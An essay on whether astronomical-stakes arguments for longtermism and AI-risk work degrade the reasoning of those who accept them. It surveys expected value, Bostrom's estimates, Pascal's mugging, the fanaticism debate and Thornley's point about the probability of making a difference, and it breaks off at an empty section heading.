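# Do arguments about astronomical stakes degrade the reasoning of those who accept them?

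## What are astronomical-stakes arguments, and what would count as degraded reasoning?

An astronomical-stakes argument is an argument that an option matters most because it slightly changes the chance of an enormously good or bad outcome, usually for a vast number of future lives. The usual example is reducing the risk of human extinction. Humanity could survive for millions of years and perhaps settle other planets, so a tiny cut in that risk might do more good, on average, than wiping out a disease. Philosophers, several of them at Oxford, developed the modern version from the early 2000s onwards. It then became influential in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers.

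Many critics reject the argument, and some also claim that accepting it makes people worse at estimating probabilities, too ready to gamble and too quick to excuse harm. Defenders answer that the stakes are real and that these failures have other causes.

### Expected value

Nearly all versions of the argument use expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can fund only one of two projects. One is certain to save 10 people. The other has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of the sure project is 10 lives, and that of the gamble is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives. Someone who ranks options by expected value alone is risk-neutral, and would choose the gamble despite its 99% chance of saving no one.

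If the prize rises to 2 million lives and the chance falls to one in 100,000, the expected value is still 20 lives, but the bet looks much worse to most people. The extreme case is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger with no evidence gets someone to comply by promising an astronomically large reward.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. He assumed that it has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars and that some 10¹⁰ people could live around an average one. The region could then hold 10²³ people, so each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. He also made the estimate for simulated people, meaning minds that run on computers. If the resources of each star can power 10⁴²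 operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, the loss is roughly 10³⁸ lives per century, or 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though the figures seem to favor haste. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Any delay that people today could cause would last years or decades, whereas galaxies last billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he claimed that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Later writers often use his title, "Astronomical Waste", for the loss that extinction would cause, though he meant the loss caused by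 delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *Astronomical waste* offers "astronomical stakes" as the term for the loss from extinction.

Bostrom also considered the view that it is no loss if future people never exist. On this view, extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the about six billion people then alive, which is terrible but comparable to world poverty or disease. The stakes become astronomical again if some people already alive might survive long enough to enjoy the expansion into space, and Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of that below 1%. But then speed matters too, because people would die waiting for the expansion. So an appeal to enormous stakes can support caution or speed, depending on whose lives count.

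In 2013 he returned to the subject with a much smaller number. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Multiply the two:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A cut in extinction risk far too small for anyone to detect therefore has the expected value of saving a hundred million people.

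*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes a bolder version from the same paper as an example of reasoning that many people find hard to accept. In this version, Bostrom gives an estimate of 10⁵² digital lives a 1% chance of being right and supposes that the risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his premises give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. A gap that large would invalidate most estimates, but the conclusion here is the same with either figure.

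Laid out in order, the argument needs roughly these steps:

1. The future could hold vastly more lives than the present does.
2. Those lives matter as much as present ones.
3. It is a great loss if they never come to exist.
4. Something people can do now changes the chance of that loss, and the change lasts.
5. The right way to rank options is by expected value, or something close to it.

A person can reject any of these steps without having misunderstood the others. The second is the least unusual. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, state it as the claim that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. The fourth is easy to misread. The tiny probability is the probability of making a difference, meaning the chance that one person's or one project's action changes whether the catastrophe happens. The catastrophe itself may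 be quite likely. As Tarsney points out, nobody thinks that humanity is sure to die out unless one particular donor acts. Extinction has some middling probability, and the donor shifts it very slightly, much as a voter slightly shifts a candidate's chance of winning.

### Longtermism, and why AI came first

The broader view behind the argument is longtermism, a word that the philosopher William MacAskill helped to coin. His post *'Longtermism'* (2019, revised 2021) defines it as the view that improving the long-run future is *a* key moral priority of our time. The strong form holds that this is *the* key priority. MacAskill came to longtermism from global health. He told Publishers Weekly in *Future People Count* (2022) that he had been giving away over a tenth of his income and had co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, before he became convinced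 that future generations deserved more attention.

Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most careful defence of the strong form in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They start from a charity that hands out malaria bednets and saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then estimate the effect of spending $100 on reducing existential risk, using three figures for the expected number of future people. Their main figure is 10²⁴. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that digital minds never exist.

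| $100 spent on | Lives if 10²⁴ to come | Lives if 10¹⁸ to come | Lives if 10¹⁴ to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The figure in the AI row is the product of several guesses. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, which they regard as very conservative, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁵. A hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of the billion, so it would lower the risk by 10⁻¹². Multiplying that by 10²⁴ future lives gives a trillion lives.

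AI is the only row that beats bednets in every column, but it also has the least data behind it. The asteroid estimate draws on impact rates and the costs of sky surveys, while Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001%, and the share of that risk that a billion dollars would remove at 0.001% as well, would get 0.001 lives per $100 in the last column and would therefore favor bednets. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable, though they grant that this is contentious.

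Other longtermists came to focus on AI by a similar route. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes a move from global poverty to factory farming, then to future generations, then to the question of which existential risks are largest and most neglected. By 2016 the organization's staff thought AI would probably be the most transformative technology of their lifetimes, and in April 2025 they decided to focus on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn the range of tasks that humans can. The case for longtermism may also weaken if the main arguments for AI risk fail, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), since so many longtermists name AI as the leading threat of the century.

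But people can be concerned about AI without accepting longtermism. 80,000 Hours says that AI would plausibly remain among its top problems for someone who cared nothing about future generations, if they expected transformative AI by 2030, because it threatens people alive today. Comparing AI safety workers with everyone else is therefore a flawed test of whether astronomical-stakes arguments degrade reasoning, since some of those workers never accepted such arguments.

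### What the charge would have to mean

In 2021, the writer Émile Torres made an early and harsh version of the charge in the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*. Torres finds the arithmetic itself appalling, but also claims that people who believe the stakes are so high "may be quite willing to use extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. This psychological claim is testable once it is clear what to measure.

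The first thing to measure is calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance and only one in fifty occurs, the forecaster is overestimating fivefold. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts on questions that get resolved. It can't be done directly for p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, because the event either has not happened yet or would leave no one to check the forecasts. Neither a high nor a low p(doom) is therefore proof of poor calibration. Researchers have to use nearer-term questions and hope that skill on those carries over.

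Excessive risk-taking is harder to define, since the word "excessive" can reflect the critic's own preference for safety. Suppose a fund bets everything it has ten times in a row, each time with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. The expected value grows to about six times the starting sum, but the chance that any money is left at the end is 0.6%. A manager who knows both numbers and still wants the bets is risk-neutral, which is a debatable position, while one who looked only at the average has made a mistake. The fair test is whether people take gambles that their own considered principles would not support, or take larger gambles at the same odds after accepting the argument than they did before.

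The last possible form of degradation is weaker moral restraint, meaning a greater readiness to lie, steal or hurt people for the sake of the future. It could show up in answers to hypothetical cases, though conduct would be better evidence. A side constraint is a rule, such as not to steal or kill, that holds even when breaking it seems to produce more good. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what people ought to do covers only decisions in which no serious side constraint is at issue, such as which charity to support or which career to choose, so it doesn't defend stealing for the sake of the long-term future. Whether readers of such arguments keep to that limit is an empirical question.

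### Strange conclusions, mistakes and harm

Disputes about whether these arguments degrade reasoning tend to confuse strange conclusions, reasoning errors and harmful conduct. Most people find it strange for a donor to pay for asteroid detection while children die of malaria. But if she accepts the five steps above, her conclusion follows from them, and a critic should dispute the steps. Another donor reads "one millionth of one percentage point" as 10⁻⁶, forgetting the percentage, and so overstates the benefit a hundredfold, a mistake he would admit on reflection. A fundraiser who invents evidence to frighten people into giving has done harm, even if her private calculations are correct.

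Any of these can occur without the others, and only the last two count towards the charge. Torres's essay mixes them. It includes a calculation in which helping a minute fraction of 10²³ future people outranks lifting a billion people out of poverty today, which is a strange conclusion. Torres also reports that longtermists pressured colleagues into abandoning joint work, which, if true, is a harmful act. The calculation is not evidence that the pressure happened or that the belief caused it. Defenders also have a bad habit of answering reports of real harm by explaining that the argument, correctly stated, never allowed it. But people act on arguments as they understand them, so a misunderstood argument can still lead to harm.

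### Changed by the argument, or drawn to it?

Even if people who accept astronomical-stakes arguments turned out to be worse calibrated or fonder of long odds than other people, that would not prove that the arguments degrade their reasoning. Accepting the arguments may change people, but the difference could also be a selection effect, because people who already like long odds, abstract sums and unpopular conclusions may be more likely to accept them. Someone who already wants to do something risky or dishonest may also adopt the argument as an excuse.

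Random exposure is the cleanest way to separate these. Researchers can give the argument to a randomly chosen half of a group, give the other half something of similar length and tone, and compare their forecasts, bets and moral judgements. Randomisation should even out earlier differences between the halves. Hoes and Gilardi tested exposure to stories about existential risk from AI, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their participants grew more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. That counts against the idea that talk of extinction crowds out all other concerns. It is less informative about whether such arguments degrade reasoning, since reading a few stories is very different from building a career on a belief, and these findings are about concern rather than judgement.

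Before-and-after measures are easier to collect but much easier to misread. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the case that AI could cause extinction. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their median p(doom) rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven wide bands and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

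The audience's starting estimate is more striking, at 45 points above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The wording differed, and AI had advanced a good deal in between, but the gap seems to exist mostly because people with high estimates came to the talk. The talk may well have had a real effect, and the shift was largest among newcomers, 60% of whom raised their estimate. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the shift came from the arguments, how much from a wish to agree with the speaker, and how much would have faded in a week. A rise in p(doom) also doesn't show that anyone's reasoning got worse, and their reasoning might have improved.

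When random exposure is impractical, the next best option is to compare forecasters who accept the argument with forecasters of similar age, education and experience who do not, on the same questions. The choice of group matters a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill would expect a selection effect in surveys of people who work on existential risk, and a much smaller one in surveys of AI researchers in general, though both groups gave a median estimate of 5% for catastrophe from AI in the two older surveys they cite.

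Discussions of rare events such as fraud or killing usually leave out the base rate. Suppose 20,000 people accept the argument and, among similar people who don't, 1 in 5,000 commits a serious fraud in a given decade. We should then expect four frauds among those who accept it even if the argument has no effect. One famous case, such as the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, isn't enough to determine whether the number is four or forty. Journalists also report a crime more heavily when the criminal has an unusual philosophy, so the cases that come to mind are a biased sample. A single case can still be evidence that the argument can contribute to harm, if diaries, messages or testimony record the person's reasoning before the act. Finding out whether the harm would have happened anyway requires a comparison with similar people who don't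 accept the argument.

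## Is it irrational to let a huge payoff outweigh a tiny probability?

Some critics think the astronomical-stakes argument goes wrong in its last step, which ranks options by expected value. Under that rule, a large enough prize can outweigh any certain good, however unlikely the prize. Philosophers have proposed several other rules, but each has strange consequences too.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem in the post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. In a later post, *Pascal's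 Muggle*, the stranger promises to save that many people instead.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an expected-value maximiser still has to ask how unlikely the story is. Yudkowsky was thinking about formal versions of Occam's razor, which halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. If the stranger's story takes 10,000 bits to write down, its probability is about one in 10³⁰¹⁰. Yet 3↑↑↑↑3 divided by 10³⁰¹⁰ is still a number too long for anyone to write out. The stranger can also add another arrow, which makes the story only a few bits longer but the threat incomparably larger. Someone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on the value of lives therefore seems bound to pay.

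Bostrom's 2009 paper, also called "Pascal's Mugging", uses much smaller numbers. As Russell (2022) retells it in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a man in a dark alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man will deliver, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, which is worth more to him than the wallet.

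Yudkowsky meant the case to illustrate a fallacy, and few people think the right response is to pay, but it is hard to say which step is the mistake. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to justify refusing without giving up standard decision theory. They borrow an old reply to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that any chance of eternity in heaven justifies belief in God. The reply is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish the belief that another would reward. Similarly, there are many possible muggers, and perhaps one of them would reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet.

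But opposing chances cancel out only if they balance exactly. With prizes this large, a difference of one part in a trillion between two tiny probabilities is enough to settle what Pascal should do. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) argues that it would be suspiciously convenient if such chances always cancelled out.

### The St Petersburg game

The same trouble arises without a liar. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected winnings are:

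½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The expected payout is infinite, so someone who ranks gambles by expected dollars should pay any price for a ticket, even though half of all tickets win $2. The traditional answer is that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. That is true, but it doesn't help when the prizes are lives and each life counts as much as the last. More oddly, the game is worth more than any prize it can pay, so a player who ranks gambles this way would trade whatever she won for a new ticket.

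### Three ways out, all of them bad

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) shows that the problem extends well beyond expected value theory. In one example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap looks like a bargain. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years, and dies that night.

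The same thing happens with lives. Suppose someone can save a million people for sure, and each trade multiplies that number by ten but cuts the chance of success by 1%, from 100% to 99%, then to 98.01%, and so on.

| Trades accepted | Chance of saving anyone | Lives saved if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10⁶ |
| 1 | 99% | 10⁷ |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰⁶ |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10⁵⁰⁶ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10¹⁰⁰⁶ |
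| 2,000 | about 2 in a billion | 10²⁰⁰⁶ |

Someone who accepts every trade has given up a million certain lives for almost nothing. There are only three ways to respond:

- **Fanaticism:** she prefers the last row to the first. In general, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some prize large enough to make the gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- **Timidity:** she refuses one of the trades. At some point she turns down a vastly better prize because of a minute loss of probability, and no prize of any size would change her mind.
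- **Intransitivity:** she thinks that each row is better than the one above it but that the last row is not better than the first.

Suppose timidity is false, so that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight loss of probability. Then a finite number of slight cuts can lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero, with the prize raised enough each time to make the new gamble better than the one before. If "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing, which is fanaticism. This proof does not use expected value, so rejecting expected value is not enough to avoid fanaticism.

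Few people in this debate accept intransitive preferences. Someone who prefers each row to the one above would pay a small fee for each trade. If she also prefers the first row to the last, she would pay again to return to where she began, and would have lost money overall. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Most of the debate is therefore about fanaticism and the various forms of timidity.

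### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. One argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let choices here depend on lives that nobody here can affect, such as those of the ancient Egyptians. In a small example from Barrett, someone can either create one happy life for sure or take a 20% chance of creating 1,000. She doesn't know how many people live in a distant galaxy, and there are five equally likely cases.

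| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if she takes the sure life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total if she gambles | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The sure life gives equal chances of totals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gamble gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, so the gamble is plainly better. But if the galaxy were empty, a person cautious enough to think a 20% chance too small to justify the gamble would take the sure life. Her choice therefore depends on strangers she can neither help nor harm. The same argument applies to a one-in-a-million chance, with a million equally likely cases instead of five.

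Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that the principle behind this seemingly strong argument for fanaticism also causes trouble for fanatics. The principle is that adding the same distant lives to two options should never change which one is better. Suppose a St Petersburg game, W, creates 2, 4 or 8 lives, and so on. Two other games, X and Y, have the same odds but create one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than either. The principle then implies that playing W here and having its result repeated in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there.

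Russell then links X and Y with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one life fewer than double W's result. If it lands tails, they swap. This leaves each game's own odds unchanged, but together they always create double W's result, the same as two copies of W. The principle therefore implies that this combination is better than itself. Since the contradiction arises for anyone who puts no upper limit on value, fanatics can't use the principle to argue against everyone else.

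The argument for fanaticism works if the principle is restricted to gambles with a finite number of outcomes. Barrett replies that this restriction removes the reason for believing the principle, which was that remote events are irrelevant however many forms they might take. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

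Fanatics also face a money pump. Suppose a fanatic holds a St Petersburg ticket and pays a small fee to swap it for a ticket to the same game played with a different coin, with every payoff a dollar higher. The second coin then lands heads on the fourth flip, so her new ticket is worth $17. She values an unplayed St Petersburg ticket above any finite sum, so she would pay any finite price to get the old one back. She ends up with her original ticket, having lost the fee and whatever the seller charged to return it.

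Infinite payoffs make the problem worse. If a tiny chance of a vast finite good is better than a modest good that is certain, the same chance of an infinite good must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a fanatic has to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Since nobody can be completely certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, a consistent fanatic would have to pursue whichever option seemed most likely to produce one, however far-fetched.

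The main defence is that our intuitions may be unreliable here. People have little feel for the difference between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10²⁰⁰⁶ lives, and when they imagine such an offer, they reasonably suspect a trick. Beckstead and Thomas take this defence seriously, but it does little to answer the money pump argument, which relies on a guaranteed loss rather than on intuitions about large numbers.

### Putting a ceiling on value

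The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to assume that value has an upper limit. If a trillion happy lives are close to that limit, then 3↑↑↑↑3 of them are only slightly better, and a tiny chance of getting them is not worth what the mugger demands. The limit also gives the St Petersburg game a finite value and blocks the money pump that fanatics are vulnerable to.

The drawback of a ceiling on value is that later lives count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would take a person very near the ceiling. She must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Near the ceiling, the extra happy years are worth less than the extra second of misery is bad, so she should choose the first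 bet. Almost nobody would choose it, and neither bet involves a tiny probability.

One reply is that every life has the same value, but a cautious person may give large totals less weight when deciding under risk. Decision theorists call these weights utilities, and utilities can have an upper limit even if value does not. The view is easier to defend as an attitude to risk, but the person still has to choose the first bet.

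A ceiling also makes distant events matter. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe may already be near its limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be a trivial improvement. A ceiling can even favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was also wonderful. Its citizens can choose an act that modestly benefits everyone alive, but only if the historians are right, or one that gives a few people a similar benefit, but only if a conspiracy covered up a terrible past. Someone who believes in a ceiling may have to choose the second, because there is much room for improvement only if the past was terrible.

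### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another approach is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Barrett lists proposed thresholds ranging from one in 10,000 (Buffon, 1777) to one in two quadrillion (the philosopher Bradley Monton, 2019). Monton's threshold makes the St Petersburg game worth about $50, since it removes every prize after roughly the fiftieth flip.

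The simplest rule for ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't work, because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into a vast number of tiny chances of ten happy years that unfold in slightly different ways. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extremes of a gamble, which they call tail discounting. With a threshold of one in a million, a person disregards any result so good that the chance of doing at least that well is below one in a million, and treats extremely bad results the same way.

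They also think it is a poor theory, because it ranks a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold no higher than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. Barrett answers that the threshold is vague. No single grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, yet heaps exist. Similarly, there may be no exact point at which a probability becomes negligible, even though one in 10²⁷ clearly is and one in ten clearly isn't. He thinks this also answers the table of 2,000 trades, which would then rest on the same confusion as the puzzle about the heap. His answer is reasonable, but it gives little guidance to someone whose probability falls between the clear cases.

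A more serious practical problem is that tail discounting depends on what would happen anyway. Barrett compares a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives with research that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of bringing about a future with 10²⁷ happy lives. A tail discounter funds the charity. Now suppose there is already a 1% chance of such a future whatever she does. The research raises that chance only very slightly, and her donation is as unlikely to matter as before. But because 1% is far above any sensible threshold, she now counts that future's value and funds the research.

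Barrett therefore prefers to discount small probabilities of making a difference. A donor who follows this rule ignores the 10⁻¹⁸ in both cases, which is what most people who dislike fanaticism want. But small differences can add up. Barrett shows this with a deliberately high threshold of 5% and three options:

- **Cold:** $1,000,000 for sure.
- **Medium:** a 95% chance of $1,000,000, plus $50 for sure.
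- **Hot:** a 90% chance of $1,000,000, plus $100 for sure.

Someone who starts with Cold will pay to move to Medium, because she ignores the 5-point drop in her chance of a million dollars and sees a gain of $50. She will then pay to move to Hot for the same reason. But her chance of the million is 10 points better with Cold than with Hot, a difference she can't ignore, so she pays to return to Cold and has spent three fees to end up where she started.

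Barrett accepts this drawback and argues that fanatics are in no position to complain, because they face a money pump of their own that can take any amount from them. He concludes that common sense should win if formal arguments can't separate the two sides. This is a persuasive reply to the claim that consistency forces everyone into fanaticism, but a weaker defence of his preferred rule, because he has to give up the very natural idea behind the table of distant lives, that a gamble is better if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every total and a better chance of reaching some. In that table, his rule would still favour the sure life if 20% counted as negligible.

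### Can anyone be consistently cautious?

Tarsney argues that thorough opposition to fanaticism is untenable. A donor usually changes a middling probability only slightly, so a thorough opponent must hold that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake.

Rejecting fanaticism can lead to circular preferences. Suppose a raffle has 1,000 equally likely tickets, each of which saves 1,000 lives if drawn. An opponent of fanaticism thinks it is always better to save one more life for certain than to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of any loss, however large. Someone offers to add one life to every ticket and take 1,000 lives from ticket 1, and she agrees. She then accepts the same offer for ticket 2, ticket 3, and so on. After 1,000 trades, every ticket has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so she is back where she started, even though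 she preferred each arrangement to the one before it. If her probability threshold were lower, the same cycle would occur with more tickets and more trades.

Someone who never lets a tiny chance of a huge payoff outweigh a large, certain benefit can avoid circular preferences only by denying that any outcome can be improved, or by denying that a certainty of something better beats a certainty of something worse. Neither denial is attractive. Tarsney also shows that tail discounting and the usual versions of a ceiling on value avoid circular preferences only because they sometimes require a person to prefer a tiny shift in probability to a large, certain benefit.

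Tarsney proposes a compromise in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026). He argues that reason permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thorough forms of fanaticism and its opposite. It also permits a person to have no settled preference between a sure good and a remote chance of a vast one. The obvious objection is that this view permits too much to give enough guidance.

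Tarsney replies that in practice the range is narrower. People are deeply uncertain about how much good and bad the universe already contains, including the lives of all past animals. As in the table of distant lives, that uncertainty can make a long shot better on any reasonable view of risk. If it spans about a billion lives, then on his assumptions a chance at a large enough prize is better than saving one person for certain, provided the chance is above roughly one in a billion. The mugger's payoff is far less likely than that, but many other long shots aren't. Someone who shares Barrett's view can reject this argument because it relies on the idea Barrett abandons.

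### How much does a strange conclusion prove?

A donor might refuse to save 1,000 people because she prefers a minute chance of saving 10²⁷. Her critics can't show that she is reasoning badly just by pointing to that choice, because any rule they adopt instead will, in some other case, lead them to prefer one second less of misery to 10⁸⁰ years of happiness or to pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Someone who has thought about these cases and accepted fanaticism despite its drawbacks may be wrong, but she hasn't made a careless mistake. Her conclusion is therefore weak evidence that astronomical-stakes arguments degrade reasoning.

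It doesn't follow that all the views are equally good, or that expected value wins by default. A common error is to tell people that rationality requires them to take the long shot. None of the results above establishes that, and the position is disputed. A person can also end up favoring long shots because of how she handles moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she weighs rival moral theories by a standard form of expected utility, even a slight credence in fanaticism will make her act like a fanatic. She would then follow a view she thinks is almost certainly false, which is a good reason to doubt that way of weighing theories.

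There are practical grounds for caution too. Anyone who would pay the mugger can be exploited by whoever names the largest number. And when a choice depends on whether a probability is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁸, an error too small to notice in ordinary life can reverse it. In Russell's sequel to the mugging, Pascal's friend advises him to allow for mistakes in his estimates when planning for the next mugger. That advice makes sense even for a committed fanatic, because it concerns the accuracy of his estimates and leaves open how he should act on them. Whether work on AI risk involves probabilities this small is a separate question, as is whether it is wise to make all-or-nothing bets repeatedly.

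## Is work on AI risk a case of Pascal's mugging?

Sceptics often say that people who worry about AI catastrophe have fallen for Pascal's mugging or Pascal's original wager. In April 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow appeared in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow, who doubts that today's techniques will ever produce intelligence, called Bengio's argument an AI version of the wager in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He objects that nobody could tell when the bet was lost. The world has already spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI, he says, and if the next few trillion produce no godlike machine, believers can always ask for more.

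That complaint applies more to the people paying to build superhuman AI than to Bengio, who wants protection in case they succeed. But it is fair to criticize Bengio for arguing from how bad the outcome would be when he should be showing that it is likely.

### The usual reply

Most defenders of this work answer that the outcome is quite likely. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. Their answers included 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody said one in a sextillion (10²¹) and then appealed to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Brennan's own reluctant guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair.

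Yudkowsky had made the general point in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He objects to Pascal's wager because its probability is minute and because rival gods might offer the opposite payoff, not because the payoff is large. He had remarked over lunch that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake, and his companion asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He often met the same response to cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. People noticed that the payoff was so large that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, concluded that the probability *was* tiny, and stopped thinking about it.

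In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he also retells an exchange between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Fermi thought there was a "remote possibility" that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. When Rabi pressed him, he said he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if we might die of it.

Yudkowsky is right that high stakes don't make a probability low, but they don't make it high either. This reply is therefore only as good as the estimates of p(doom) behind it, and it may also address the wrong question.

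### The coin at the end of time

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who co-wrote *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) that both sides focus on the wrong number. Thornley asks us to imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance he is telling the truth is one in a bajillion, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people.

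If a bajillion is 10¹⁵, paying the stranger rescues five people from hell in expectation (10¹⁶ people × 10⁻¹⁵ × ½, where the ½ is there because the coin might have landed heads anyway). You object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging. The stranger says it can't be, because the chance that everyone goes to hell is 50%.

If a mugger claims that handing over a wallet could prevent a catastrophe, a high baseline risk of that catastrophe is not a reason to comply, because the probability that the wallet changes anything is still tiny. Similarly, telling someone that p(doom) is 20% doesn't answer her worry that pursuing a career in AI safety would be giving in to a mugging. She needs to know the probability that her work would make a difference.

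One commenter on Thornley's post objected that people usually cite a high p(doom) when discussing what society should do. A government that takes a 20% risk seriously can probably do something about it, the commenter argued, so in that context a high p(doom) is a good reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging. Thornley agreed, but said he mostly hears it offered to individuals, for whom the assumption that they can reduce the risk is far too doubtful to leave unstated.

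He thinks individuals do have a good enough chance. His reasons are that the outcome is still very uncertain and that his readers are at most about four steps removed from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence them indirectly. Another reader added that policymakers are fairly easy to meet and that AI has not yet become a partisan issue in the United States. These are reasons to think that the probability is well above one in a bajillion, but they are far from being an estimate. A great many people are within four steps of a president, and most of them have no influence on him.

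### One person's share

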